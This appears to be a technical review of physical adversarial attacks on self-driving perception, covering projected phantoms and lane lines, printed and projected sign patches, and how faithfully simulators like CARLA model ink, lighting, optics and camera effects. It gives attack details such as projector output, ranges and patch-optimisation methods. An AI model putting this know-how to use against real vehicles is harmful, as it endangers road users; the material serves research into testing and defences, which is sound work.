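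To test the effect of ambient light, the researchers made 20 drives in every hour of the day. The attack worked at all hours, but best in the evening and at night. It was easier on the white screen than it would be on asphalt or brick, which reflect much less light. In a separate demonstration, a drone carried the projector on a city street with a limit of 30 km/h, and the device displayed a limit of 90 km/h.

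A year later, *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) tested a system that does control the car. When a picture of a pedestrian was projected onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X, its Autopilot braked, slowing the car from 18 to 14 mph. This demonstration is direct evidence of a system-level effect, but it did not measure a success rate. The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a flat picture as an obstacle. Nassi and colleagues think the manufacturer chose to trust the camera in such cases as a precaution, but they had no access to the software.

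They also built a defence, GhostBusters, which uses four small networks to check a detected sign's brightness, surface, surroundings and apparent depth. They report a true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. The defence relies on physical flaws in the projection, such as brick showing through the picture, so a simulation without those flaws would test it unfairly.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tested projected lane lines on a small robot car that steered itself. A network predicted a target point on the road from the camera image, and a simple controller turned that point into a steering command. Each run lasted 13 seconds, and the projector switched on after five. Over ten runs, the steering command differed from its normal average by 0.274, compared with 0.018 in runs without an attack.

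The difference is large, and the test was both physical and closed-loop. But the researchers did not measure the car's path, so we don't know whether, or how far, it left its course. They controlled the room's lighting carefully but don't give the projector's brightness, and without both light levels nobody can calculate the contrast of the false lines or reproduce them in a simulator. The published results also include no drive past a plain patch of light, which might have disturbed the steering by itself. The car travelled at only 1 to 2 metres a second and had no map or second sensor to check the camera against.

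### Patterns projected onto signs and cars

Lovisotto and colleagues optimised patterns to hide a real stop sign from four networks. Two of them, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, find objects in a whole scene, while LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN classify a cropped picture of a sign.

The researchers first projected 27 plain colours onto the sign and recorded each one with a webcam, which took less than two minutes. They then trained a small neural network to predict the camera's colour from the colours of the sign and the light. Because this model is differentiable, they could use it with Expectation over Transformation to optimise a 25-by-25 grid of coloured squares for many sizes, angles and backgrounds.

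The projector stood 2 metres from the sign and put about 800 lux on it. The researchers then varied the light in the room and filmed the sign from distances of up to 12 metres. This table gives the share of frames in which each network missed the sign, when the pattern was optimised for that network. The contrast is calculated as above, on the assumption that all 800 lux came from the projector:

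| Ambient light | Contrast | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

Another table in the paper gives slightly higher figures for GTSRB-CNN but an equally clear decline. Attacks on networks they weren't made for weakened even sooner as the light increased. Patterns made for YOLOv3 hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 73.4% of frames at 120 lux and 3.6% at 300 lux.

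Shortly before sunset, with about 120 lux on the sign, Lovisotto and colleagues drove towards it at 10 to 15 km/h and filmed the approach with a phone. They reused the patterns made indoors. The two classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN missed it in over 77% of frames. This is good evidence that the colour model works in a new place when the light level is the same. But the test was open-loop, and the video began only 18 metres from the sign. That is less than the braking distance at 35 mph, so the video can't show whether a car at that speed would have detected the sign in time to stop.

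The projector also has to be close to the sign. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that a $3,200 model could supply 800 lux from 7.5 metres away, and a $44,379 model from 13 metres.

Cars are harder targets than signs because their surfaces curve. Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, projected a chequerboard onto the back of a one-tenth-scale model car and marked where its corners fell. They used these points to calculate how the surface would distort any other projected image, then combined this with a colour model like Lovisotto and colleagues'.

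They report a success rate of up to 100%, but only for YOLOv3, in 100 lux of ambient light, from 1.5 to 2 metres away and within 7.5 degrees of straight behind the car. Averaged over the wider range of angles at 1.5 metres, the detectors missed the car this often:

| Ambient light | YOLOv3: no attack / attack | Mask R-CNN: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0% / 59% | 26% / 46% |
| 200 lux | 0% / 31% | 30% / 36% |
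| 500 lux | 0% / 23% | 25% / 18% |

At 500 lux, Mask R-CNN missed the car less often with the attack than without it. The result at 200 lux is also weak, because the attack added only six percentage points to an already high miss rate.

Zhou and colleagues compare their test distances to 15 to 25 metres on a real road. The geometry scales this way, but at ten times the distance the same projector and lens would spread the picture over a hundred times the area, leaving 1% of the illumination. A longer lens that lit only the patch could recover much of this loss, but the test can't show that a 3,000-lumen projector would work from 15 metres. Zhou and colleagues also say that the attack works only on objects that are still or moving slowly relative to the projector.

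### A masked spotlight or a glowing decal

One way to simulate a projector in a simulator such as CARLA is to place an image mask in front of a spotlight, which works much like a real projector. In Unreal Engine 4, such a mask normally changes only the light's brightness, so a coloured picture needs overlapping red, green and blue spotlights, each with its own mask.

The other option is a glowing decal, a picture that the engine lays over a surface and treats as a light source. This is easier, and the canvas that Boloor and colleagues added to CARLA's roads could serve as one if its material glowed. But a decal adds a fixed amount of light m where a projector would add aP, so it is accurate only if the experimenter calculates the right m for each point on the surface.

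Suppose that a projector draws a white lane line with 1,000 lux, and the line crosses both asphalt that reflects 10% of the light and an old road marking that reflects 80%. The experimenter sets the decal's glow to 100, which is correct for the asphalt. An additive decal keeps the road's reflected light and adds the glow, while an opaque decal replaces the road's light entirely:

| Surface and ambient light | No projection | Real projector | Additive decal | Opaque decal |
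|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt, 10 lux | 1 | 101 | 101 | 100 |
| Old marking, 10 lux | 8 | 808 | 108 | 100 |
| Asphalt, 10,000 lux | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Old marking, 10,000 lux | 8,000 | 8,800 | 8,100 | 100 |

The additive decal handles ambient light correctly but gets the surface colour wrong. At night, the old marking should shine eight times as brightly as the asphalt around it, but with the decal the two look almost the same. The opaque decal is wrong in daylight as well, because it produces a dark stripe, which no projector can do. If the experimenter makes it brighter until it shows up at noon, he is simulating a far more powerful projector. The unlit patches that Wong and colleagues used to avoid bleaching work like opaque decals, so they would be a poor model of projected light. (Their "patch projection" is the geometric step that places a patch in the camera frame, and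 has nothing to do with a projector.)

Decals are also inaccurate on curved surfaces. A real beam spreads with distance and delivers less light per square metre where it strikes a surface at an angle, half as much at 60 degrees from head-on. A simple decal stretches the picture around the curve but keeps its brightness the same.

The error with shadows could matter most in traffic. If a pedestrian walks through a real beam, part of the picture disappears from the road and appears on his clothes. A decal would leave the whole picture on the road. The spotlight reproduces this effect correctly if the engine calculates its shadows, though it may still render glossy paint and the reflective coating of road signs incorrectly.

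### What a closed-loop test would have to model

The closest published work seems to be *Embodied Laser Attack* (2023), which aims a laser at traffic signs in CARLA. It recorded videos of four kinds of sign under attack, with 100 test frames for each, and ran the classifiers on them afterwards. This open-loop test included no driving agent, so it doesn't show whether a car would run a stop sign or obey a false speed limit.

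A closed-loop test would need to measure the projector's light and the daylight in the same units. CARLA's weather presets are not labelled in lux, so the experimenter would have to calibrate each one, for example by comparing the brightness of a white card in the scene with and without a spotlight of known strength. The simulated projector needs a position, a lens angle, a total output and a response curve. Its image must be dimmer when projected onto a sign from 13 metres away than from 2 metres.

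The simulation also has to include the car's headlights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary headlights made no noticeable difference to their sign, but a phantom on the road lies directly in the beam. As the car approaches, its headlights brighten the road and make the phantom fainter. The phantom may disappear just before the car reaches it, but the attack has still worked if the car has already braked.

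The timing of a simulated camera can affect whether a short projection works as an attack. In a simulation running at ten frames a second, a phantom that lasts a tenth of a second appears in one frame, so a tracker that requires three detections in a row would ignore it. A real camera running at 30 frames a second would capture the phantom in about three frames. Lovisotto and colleagues found that their webcam took a few frames to settle after the projected colour changed, whereas a simulated camera may respond at once.

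The simulator must also give the other sensors the right data. A phantom pedestrian has no depth, so radar and LiDAR should detect only the road beneath it. A masked spotlight does this automatically. Using a three-dimensional model of a person as a shortcut would test a different attack.

A test of an optimised pattern needs to repeat each drive with the projector off, with even light, with a random pattern of the same total brightness and with the optimised pattern. A phantom lane line needs a similar control, such as the same amount of light scattered over the road without forming a shape. Running these tests at ambient light levels from 10 to 10,000 lux would show the contrast at which the car's driving starts to change, which may be well above the contrast at which its detector first makes mistakes.

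## How faithfully do simulators reproduce printing, lighting and the camera's view?

A simulated poster can have exactly the right size but the wrong colours, so calling a whole test realistic or unrealistic makes little sense. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap for particular aspects, such as the camera image or vehicle motion, and notes that one experiment can combine real and simulated parts. The size and shape of an adversarial pattern in the camera image are easy to calculate from geometry, but its colours depend on ink, paper and weather, which researchers have modelled much less well.

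### What a printer does to a pattern

An optimiser can choose any mixture of red, green and blue, but a printer is limited to its gamut, the range of colours its inks can produce on a particular paper. Very saturated blues and greens often lie outside the gamut and print duller. Printed black still reflects a little light, and printed white is only as bright as the paper.

Researchers usually deal with this by adding a non-printability score (NPS) to the objective. Sharif and colleagues introduced the score for printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. It adds up how far each pixel of the patch is from the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives it as

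$$\mathrm{NPS}(p) = \sum_{i} \min_{c \in C} \lVert p_i - c \rVert^2$$

Here pᵢ is the colour of pixel i, and C is the list of printable colours. Suppose the patch contains a pure blue pixel, (0, 0, 1), and the nearest printable colour is (0.15, 0.20, 0.55). The pixel adds 0.15² + 0.20² + 0.45², or about 0.27, to the score. A pixel whose colour is on the list adds nothing.

The score is only a penalty, so the optimiser will keep an unprintable colour if it helps the attack enough. A low score also doesn't guarantee the right colour on paper. If the printer darkens mid-grey, a patch full of mid-grey can score zero and still print too dark. To produce a colour on the list, the printer may need to be sent a different colour value.

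Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, measured this kind of shift for patches that hide people from detectors. They found that printed patches were usually darker than the digital ones, by an average of 30 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each time they tested a candidate patch, they therefore subtracted 30 from all three colour channels, and they also blurred the patch slightly. In their illustration, a patch made without these corrections worked digitally but failed when printed, while one made with them worked both digitally and in print. This single pair of examples can't show how often the corrections help, or whether the darkening or the blur made the difference.

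Subtracting a constant is also a crude model of ink. It turns pixel values of 200 and 60 into 170 and 30, so the difference stays at 140. If the print instead reflected a fifth less light everywhere and the pixel values fell in proportion, they would become 160 and 48, a difference of 112. A network that responds to contrast might react differently to the two prints. The average of 30 also depends on the camera and lighting Liang and colleagues used to record the prints, so it may not apply to other setups.

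Fine detail is another problem, because ink spreads and cameras blur. The usual penalty for it is total variation, which Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, calculate as

$$\mathrm{TV}(p) = \sum_{n} \sqrt{\Delta_{\text{below}}(n)^2 + \Delta_{\text{right}}(n)^2}$$

For each pixel n of the patch, the two Δ terms are the differences between its value and the values of its neighbours below and to the right. A 300 by 300 pixel checkerboard of single black and white pixels scores about 127,000, while a patch of the same size that is black on one half and white on the other scores 300. Minimising the score therefore favours large, even areas. But the formula includes neither the size of the print nor the distance of the camera, so the score can't be used to tell which details will survive.

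### Can a generic list of colours replace a test print?

The NPS depends on the list of printable colours, and many researchers take a standard list instead of measuring their own printer. Tan and colleagues made their own list by printing a palette on the printer they would use for the patches, photographing it with a phone, and reducing the result to 30 representative colours. They then printed three optimised patches on T-shirts and compared the hues in photographs of the shirts with those in the files. The similarity was about 0.82 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete mismatch.

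They conclude that the NPS greatly reduced the loss of colour. This is hard to judge because they didn't print a patch optimised without the NPS. Their comparison of hues also leaves out brightness, which is what changed in Liang and colleagues' prints. It counts how often each hue occurs but not where, so shuffling all of a patch's pixels wouldn't change the result.

A more careful test comes from aerial imaging. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed patches for the roofs of vehicles seen from above. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure which colours one printer could reproduce. Then they optimised two kinds of patch that shared all 17 recorded settings except the available colours. One could use only the measured colours, and the other could use colours spread evenly over the whole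 RGB range. They made each patch three times from different random starts and tested it under 13 conditions, using several kinds of network. They adjusted every success rate by subtracting the rate of a control patch of the same size.

The patches with measured colours did better on three of the six standard networks that label every pixel, although we might expect a limited set of inks to weaken the attack. They did worse on a network that finds objects from a text description and on two of the four object detectors, but neither kind of patch had much effect on any detector.

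Shrestha and colleagues made 11 more patches to find out why. The success rate showed no trend as the number of inks varied from 3 to 32, and more saturated colours did not help. But among palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation, the success rate above the control ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%, depending on which hues they contained.

A generic list of printable colors therefore can't replace a test print for predicting how well a particular patch will work. The wrong list may make the simulated attack look stronger or weaker than anything the printer can produce. However, this evidence covers only one printer and views from the air. When Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed decals, they found no measurable effect, but the test was too small to rule out the rate found in simulation. They showed that the palette changes the simulated result, but not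 that a measured palette makes the printed decal work.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) varied the weight of the NPS from 0 to 0.5, using a list of 30 colours, and the patches worked about equally well throughout. This seems to suggest the opposite, but they compared the patches only in rendered images, where unprintable colours are no disadvantage. Their result shows that keeping to printable colours barely weakens the attack, but not how much it helps once the patch is printed.

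A generic list of printable colours is good enough to exclude the most unrealistic ones during a first search. Before drawing conclusions about a real poster, it is worth printing a colour chart on the same material and photographing it with a similar camera, which takes far less work than the simulation.

### A linear model of light

Light can change the colours of a patch much more than ink does. Yang and colleagues used one linear colour map for every frame. In REAP, the benchmark of real road-sign photographs, Hingun and colleagues gave each sign its own correction:

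$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

P is the patch, α sets its contrast and β sets its darkest value. β is the 20th percentile of the real sign's pixel values, and α is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. For example, if these percentiles are 0.10 and 0.45 for a sign in the shade, then β is 0.10 and α is 0.35, so black parts of the patch appear at 0.10 and white parts at 0.45. Without this correction, the patch's values would run from 0 to 1, nearly three times the range.

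The correction uses the same two numbers for red, green and blue across the whole sign, so it can't make a patch orange at sunset or put half of it in shadow. A faded or dirty sign may look like a clean sign in poor light, and the patch will then be too dull. Yang and colleagues' map can represent coloured light, but it needs calibration drives, which nobody can make for an old street photograph.

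To check the method on real objects, Hingun and colleagues photographed each of 11 signs in four places with different light, with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs. They then rendered the patch onto each photograph without one and compared the colours with those in the other photograph. The typical error was 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 on the scale from 0 to 255. That is almost as large as the average darkening that Liang and colleagues measured. Some of the error probably comes from ink, because only the real patches were printed.

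More flexible formulas did no better. A polynomial fitted to each sign had an error of 0.113, and a method that matches the average and spread of the colours had an error of 0.117. The shape of the curve is therefore probably not the main problem. The remaining error may come from uneven light, reflections and ink, which no formula fitted to the pixel values of the bare sign can account for.

### How realistic light changes the success rate

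Hingun and colleagues compared REAP with a synthetic benchmark like those in earlier work, which places a clean drawing of a sign on random backgrounds and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. For this comparison, they grouped the real signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The table shows how often the patch made a detector miss or misclassify a sign that it had recognised without the patch:

| Patch size | Faster R-CNN: synthetic / REAP | YOLOF: synthetic / REAP | DINO: synthetic / REAP |
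|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

The synthetic test overstated the attack's success rate in every case, by up to 50 percentage points. Existing attacks failed on most realistic images, but this result depends on patch size. The largest patches, which cover much of the sign, succeeded more than 80% of the time even on real photographs.

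Hingun and colleagues also switched off the lighting correction while keeping the rest of the benchmark the same. The attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN, probably because an uncorrected patch keeps its full contrast when nothing else in the photograph does, and so stands out more than a printed patch could. Simplifying the geometry had less effect.

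The two benchmarks correlate so poorly that discounting every synthetic result by the same amount would not remove the error. Synthetic signs also distort tests of defences. After Hingun and colleagues trained YOLOF on patched images, the small patch still worked on 73.4% of the synthetic signs but only 12.7% of the real ones, so anyone who ran only the synthetic test would have concluded that the defence hardly worked.

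REAP remains an approximation. It used the 44 pairs of photographs to check whether the colours and corners were right, but this check did not measure whether the printed patches fooled the detectors as often as the rendered ones.

### Gloss, shadow, water and night

A game engine calculates the light instead of fitting it to a photograph, so it can draw the edge of a shadow across a patch. Phute and colleagues report that patterns optimised without such light often become less effective once the engine renders them, and Wong and colleagues had to deal with bleaching in CARLA. But the result is only as accurate as the material settings, which someone has to choose.

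Many simulated patches are perfectly matte, so they look equally bright from every direction. Real surfaces also act partly as mirrors. Leaving out constant factors, the light that reaches the camera from a surface with a smooth coating is roughly

$$L = (1-r)\,aE + rS$$

As before, a is the share of light that the pattern reflects and E is the incoming light. S is the brightness of whatever the surface mirrors towards the camera, such as the sky, and r is the share of that brightness it mirrors. A laminated poster seen from the front has an r of about 4%, so mirrored light does little harm to the pattern unless the poster mirrors the sun.

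Surfaces reflect more light like a mirror at shallow angles, which could seriously reduce the contrast of road patches in the rain. A smooth film of water reflects only about 2% of the light that meets it head-on. But a camera 1.3 metres above the road sees the surface 20 metres ahead at an angle of less than 4 degrees, where the film reflects about two-thirds. On a dry road, a pattern whose dark parts reflect 10% of the light and whose light parts reflect 90% has a contrast of 9 to 1. If the film reflects a sky as bright as a perfectly white surface, the dark and light parts appear about 70% and 97% as bright as that surface, and the contrast falls to about 1.4 to 1. The loss would usually be smaller on real asphalt, which is rough and breaks up the reflection. An upright sign largely avoids the problem because it faces the camera.

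In Yang and colleagues' simulated drives, rain reduced the average penalty from painted rectangles by only about a fifth. The simulation may understate the effect of rain. A canvas added to the simulated road reflects the sky only if its own material includes that effect, so it may look dry while the asphalt around it looks wet. A single close-up image from the simulator would be enough to check this.

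Shadows are a problem mainly for pasted patches, because most formulas brighten or darken the whole patch evenly. On a real road, a tree or passing truck can shade only half of the patch, and the edge between sun and shade may be stronger than anything in the pattern. A rendering engine puts that edge in the right place if the buildings, trees and sun are modeled accurately, but researchers still have to include such cases in the test.

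At night, most of the light comes from the car's headlights. Road signs have a coating that reflects this light back towards the car, while ordinary paper scatters it in all directions. A paper patch may therefore look almost black against the bright sign, whatever its daytime colours. A simulator that gives the sign and the patch the same matte material would not reproduce this contrast. The camera also needs a longer exposure at night, which adds noise and motion blur.

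### How many pixels the pattern gets

The camera's view is the easiest part to calculate. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree field of view has a focal length of 960 pixels, so a one-metre panel facing it spans 32 pixels at 30 metres and 96 at 10 metres.

A flat mark on the road gets far fewer pixels. If the camera is h metres above the road, a mark of length ℓ centred Z metres ahead has a height in the image of

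$$f h \left( \frac{1}{Z - \ell/2} - \frac{1}{Z + \ell/2} \right) \approx \frac{f h \ell}{Z^2}$$

With a focal length of 960 pixels and a camera 1.3 metres above the road, a one-metre-long road mark 20 metres away has a height in the image of 960 × 1.3 × (1/19.5 − 1/20.5), or about 3 pixels.

| Distance | Width of a 1 m panel | Height of a 1 m mark on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 24 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
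| 30 m | 32 pixels | 1.4 pixels |
| 20 m | 48 pixels | 3.1 pixels |
| 10 m | 96 pixels | 12.5 pixels |
| 5 m | 192 pixels | 50 pixels |

Halving the distance doubles the panel's width in the image but makes the road mark four times as high. The mark's height in the image also increases with the height of the camera. From a van with its camera 2 metres up, the mark at 20 metres would be nearly 5 pixels high, so a road patch optimised for a low car looks stretched in the van's camera image.

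Many networks shrink the image before processing it. If the software reduces the frame to 640 pixels across, the panel at 30 metres is about 11 pixels wide and the road mark at 20 metres is only one pixel high. A test that uses the right lens but skips this step gives the network detail it would never receive in the car.

Small errors in position also matter more for the road mark than for the panel. *ALLUDE* warns about errors of a couple of pixels in pasted patches. Two pixels are about 2% of the panel's width at 10 metres, but almost two-thirds of the road mark's height at 20 metres.

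Shrestha and colleagues used a similar calculation to limit the detail in their patches. If a pattern has R pixels across a print s metres wide, and each pixel of the camera image covers g metres, the number of pattern pixels that fall within one image pixel is

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

Their patch had 256 pixels across 2 metres, and each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, or about 7 patch pixels (ρ ≈ 7). They therefore blurred the pattern by a matching amount during optimisation, so that the optimiser would not rely on detail the camera could not record. This filter removes the right amount of detail for a given height, whereas total variation only discourages fine detail in general.

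On the road, g equals Z/f, so it shrinks as the car approaches. A 300-pixel pattern on the one-metre panel has about nine pattern pixels per image pixel at 30 metres and three at 10 metres. A driving test therefore needs a filter that adjusts with distance. A game engine applies one automatically when it draws a distant texture, but a researcher who pastes patches into images has to add it.

### Blur, lenses and image processing

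Tan and colleagues included distance in a different way. They blurred the patch more as the person wearing it became smaller in the image. This is a reasonable model of lost resolution and poor focus, but motion blur behaves in the opposite way. If a car passes a panel at speed v, X metres to the side of its path, the panel moves across the image during an exposure of t seconds by about

$$\frac{f X v\, t}{Z^2}$$

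At 36 km/h, a panel 4 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead moves about 4 pixels across the camera image during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, and 13 pixels during a thirtieth. At 30 metres, it moves less than 1.5 pixels even with the longer exposure. So on a dark evening, when exposures are longer, motion can blur away details smaller than about 13 centimetres when the panel is close and looks largest. Bumps in a real road add blur that a smooth virtual street lacks.

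The simple formulas above also assume a lens that keeps straight lines straight. Wide-angle lenses often bend them, and two lenses with the same field of view can show the same object at different sizes. In one common type, a point's distance from the image centre is proportional to its angle from the lens axis. With 1,920 pixels across 90 degrees, such a lens shows the panel straight ahead at 30 metres about 41 pixels wide instead of 32, which is more than a quarter wider, and squeezes objects near the edges. Researchers who know the real camera can correct for this by calibration, but if they use the simulator's default lens to make claims about a production car with this type of lens, they will underestimate the panel's size in the image.

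Most digital cameras also record only one colour at each pixel. In the usual layout, two pixels in each block of four measure green, one measures red and one measures blue, so only 16 columns across the 32-pixel panel measure red. Software fills in the missing values, and the camera then reduces noise, sharpens edges, adjusts the white balance and often compresses the image. A simulator normally calculates all three colours at every pixel, so fine coloured patterns keep more detail than they would in a real image.

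Many LED panels switch their lights on and off faster than people can see, so a short exposure may capture only some of the lights on. Many cameras also read their rows of pixels one after another, which can turn the flicker into dark bands. A simulated screen that glows steadily produces neither effect. The difference could matter for attacks such as Patel and colleagues' billboard or Sun and colleagues' screen on a car, both of which were tested in CARLA.

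### One fixed patch in a reconstructed scene

REAP uses real lighting but fixed views, while CARLA allows any view of an artificial town. Yuan and Zhang's AdvScene, from May 2026, is meant to let the camera move freely through a real place. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce a set of photographs. Software can then render the scene from positions where nobody took a picture.

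The test proceeds as follows:

1. Photograph an object without a patch from many positions and reconstruct the scene.
2. Choose one view and optimise a patch for it.
3. Add the patch to the reconstructed surface with new blobs that must stay close to that surface.
4. Keep the patch fixed, move the virtual camera, and record where the attack still works.

Yuan and Zhang use the term "operational envelope" for the set of conditions in which the attack works. The envelope is more informative than a single success rate because a car approaching a sign passes through only some of those conditions.

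To check the method, they printed patches and attached them to seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 photographs per object and rendered the digital patch from the same camera positions. They also tested a flat overlay, which warps the patch and pastes it onto the rendered image. The table gives the success rate against an image classifier for some of the distances and angles:

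| Distance | Angle from head-on | Printed patch | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All photographs | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

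At close range, AdvScene predicted whether the printed patch would work much better than the overlay did. From less than a metre away and at a steep angle, the printed patch almost never worked, but the overlay predicted success in 60% of cases. Yuan and Zhang think the overlay made the patch look too much as it does from the front. Beyond 3 metres, however, the overlay underestimated the patch's success.

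Yuan and Zhang summarise the last row of the table as 99.3% consistency between AdvScene and the photographs. This figure is misleading because it compares only the two overall averages, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene predicted about 1.7 times the real success rate. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the object covers too few pixels at that distance, so small errors in the reconstruction or the camera's position have a greater effect. They treat only the results at short and medium range as reliable.

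A car has to recognise a stop sign from much further away than 3 metres. Yuan and Zhang also ran AdvScene on 28 street scenes from Waymo's driving data, and found that the patches lost their effect faster than on objects photographed from all sides. The losses were also uneven, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. These results are plausible, but there were no printed patches in those streets to confirm them.

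When Yuan and Zhang moved a patch from one reconstructed scene to another with the same kind of object, it worked hardly better than no patch. If a patch doesn't carry over between reconstructions of two real places, there is little reason to expect one made in a virtual town to work on a real street without further effort. But Yuan and Zhang optimised each patch from a single view in one scene, to produce one particular wrong label. A patch optimised over many places might carry over better.

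AdvScene doesn't change the lighting. Yuan and Zhang say their tests leave out effects such as shadows, weather, reflections, motion blur and print flaws. They tested only classifiers and detectors, without a driving agent.

### How much variation is enough?

Expectation over Transformation can make up for a simulator's errors only if its random range includes the real conditions, and the ranges for brightness are often narrow. In the table below, 1 means the original pixel value:

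| Case | Brightness factor |
|---|---|
| Yuan and Zhang, weak setting | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Wong and colleagues | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Yuan and Zhang, default setting | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Yuan and Zhang, strongest setting | 0.65 to 1.35 |
| Patch in shade beside a sunlit road | About 0.35 to 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the shaded patch receives a tenth to a fifth of the light that falls on the road, that the camera sets its exposure for the road, and that its software brightens dark areas in the usual way. Changing brightness alone doesn't reach these values, even at the strongest setting. Yuan and Zhang also varied contrast and colour, so a few combinations of the three may come close.

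Dusk can change a patch's pixel values less than shade does, although there is much less light. The whole street darkens together and the camera compensates with a longer exposure, so the patch may stay within a few percent of its usual values. A longer exposure can't correct for a shadow that falls on the patch alone. It therefore helps to vary the brightness of the patch and the background separately, as Patel and colleagues did for their billboard.

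Wider ranges of random variation clearly help patches withstand changes of view, up to a point. Without random variation, Yuan and Zhang's patches failed almost everywhere except near the original view. The default setting, which rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees and scales it by 0.7 to 1.25, made them work over a much larger area. The strongest setting brought no consistent further gain. When the viewing angle changed, patches optimised with geometric changes alone did nearly as well as those optimised with the full set, while blur, noise and compression alone barely helped. The light in these scenes never changed, so the comparison can't show how widely brightness should vary.

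Adding random colour changes while optimising a patch may not make it much more effective. Hingun and colleagues tried three strengths of colour change when optimising patches for REAP. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of the signs with the ordinary patch and between 15.5% and 16.1% with the patches optimised this way. Dim light reduces the pattern's contrast, and optimising with more colours doesn't restore it.

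The range of simulated conditions matters most in the final test. A patch optimised for too narrow a range will be weak, but a good test will reveal this. If researchers also test the patch within that narrow range, as happens when the simulator renders it in the same colours at noon and in the shade, its success rate will be much higher than it would be on a real street.

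## Do attacks that work in simulation also work on real roads?

A direct test of a simulator's predictions would use the same pattern, network, camera, distances and speed in the simulator and on a street. Most published comparisons change several of these conditions. If the attack is weaker outdoors, the cause may be a smaller poster or a different network, and the simulator's prediction may still have been accurate.

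### From photographs to CARLA to a printed poster

Before building CARLA-GeAR, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues attacked networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, they pasted patches into photographs, rendered patches on billboards in CARLA, and finally printed one and photographed it outdoors.

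They measured the damage with mean intersection over union (mIoU):

$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|P_k \cap G_k|}{|P_k \cup G_k|}$$

K is the number of classes, P_k is the set of pixels that the network labels as class k, and G_k is the set of pixels that actually belong to class k. Suppose 1,000 pixels show a pedestrian and the network labels 900 pixels as pedestrian, 800 of them correctly. The pedestrian class then scores 800/1,100, or 0.73. A successful patch lowers the average score over all classes.

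The usual objective for such an attack adds up the errors of all pixels. An optimiser can increase that total by making the network more confident about labels that are already wrong, without changing any others. Nesti and colleagues therefore divided the pixels outside the patch into those that the network still labels correctly and those it already mislabels, and combined the two gradients:

$$g = \gamma\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{right}}}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{right}} \rVert} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{wrong}} \rVert}$$

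The weight γ is the share of these pixels with a correct label. It is high at first, so the objective mainly rewards changing more labels. As γ falls, the objective increasingly rewards keeping the wrong labels wrong. On photographs, with Expectation over Transformation, this method converged after about 25 passes through the images. The usual objective was still improving slowly after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours.

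The photographs came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The researchers optimised patches on 250 of them and tested the patches on 500 others. They optimised one version of the patch in the centre of every image and the other using EoT, with random changes of position, size and noise.

The CARLA experiments used three billboards of 3.75 by 7.5 metres, with new patches optimised for each from 150 rendered images. They also added a third version, which used the exact positions of the camera and billboard to warp the patch into place. The finished patches were then attached to the billboards in the Unreal editor, and the test views were rendered again.

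The table shows how much further an optimised patch of 150 by 300 pixels lowered the mIoU than a random pattern did. The CARLA figures are averages over the three billboards:

| Network | Photographs: fixed position | Photographs: EoT | CARLA: fixed position | CARLA: EoT | CARLA: exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| BiSeNet | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
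| DDRNet | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

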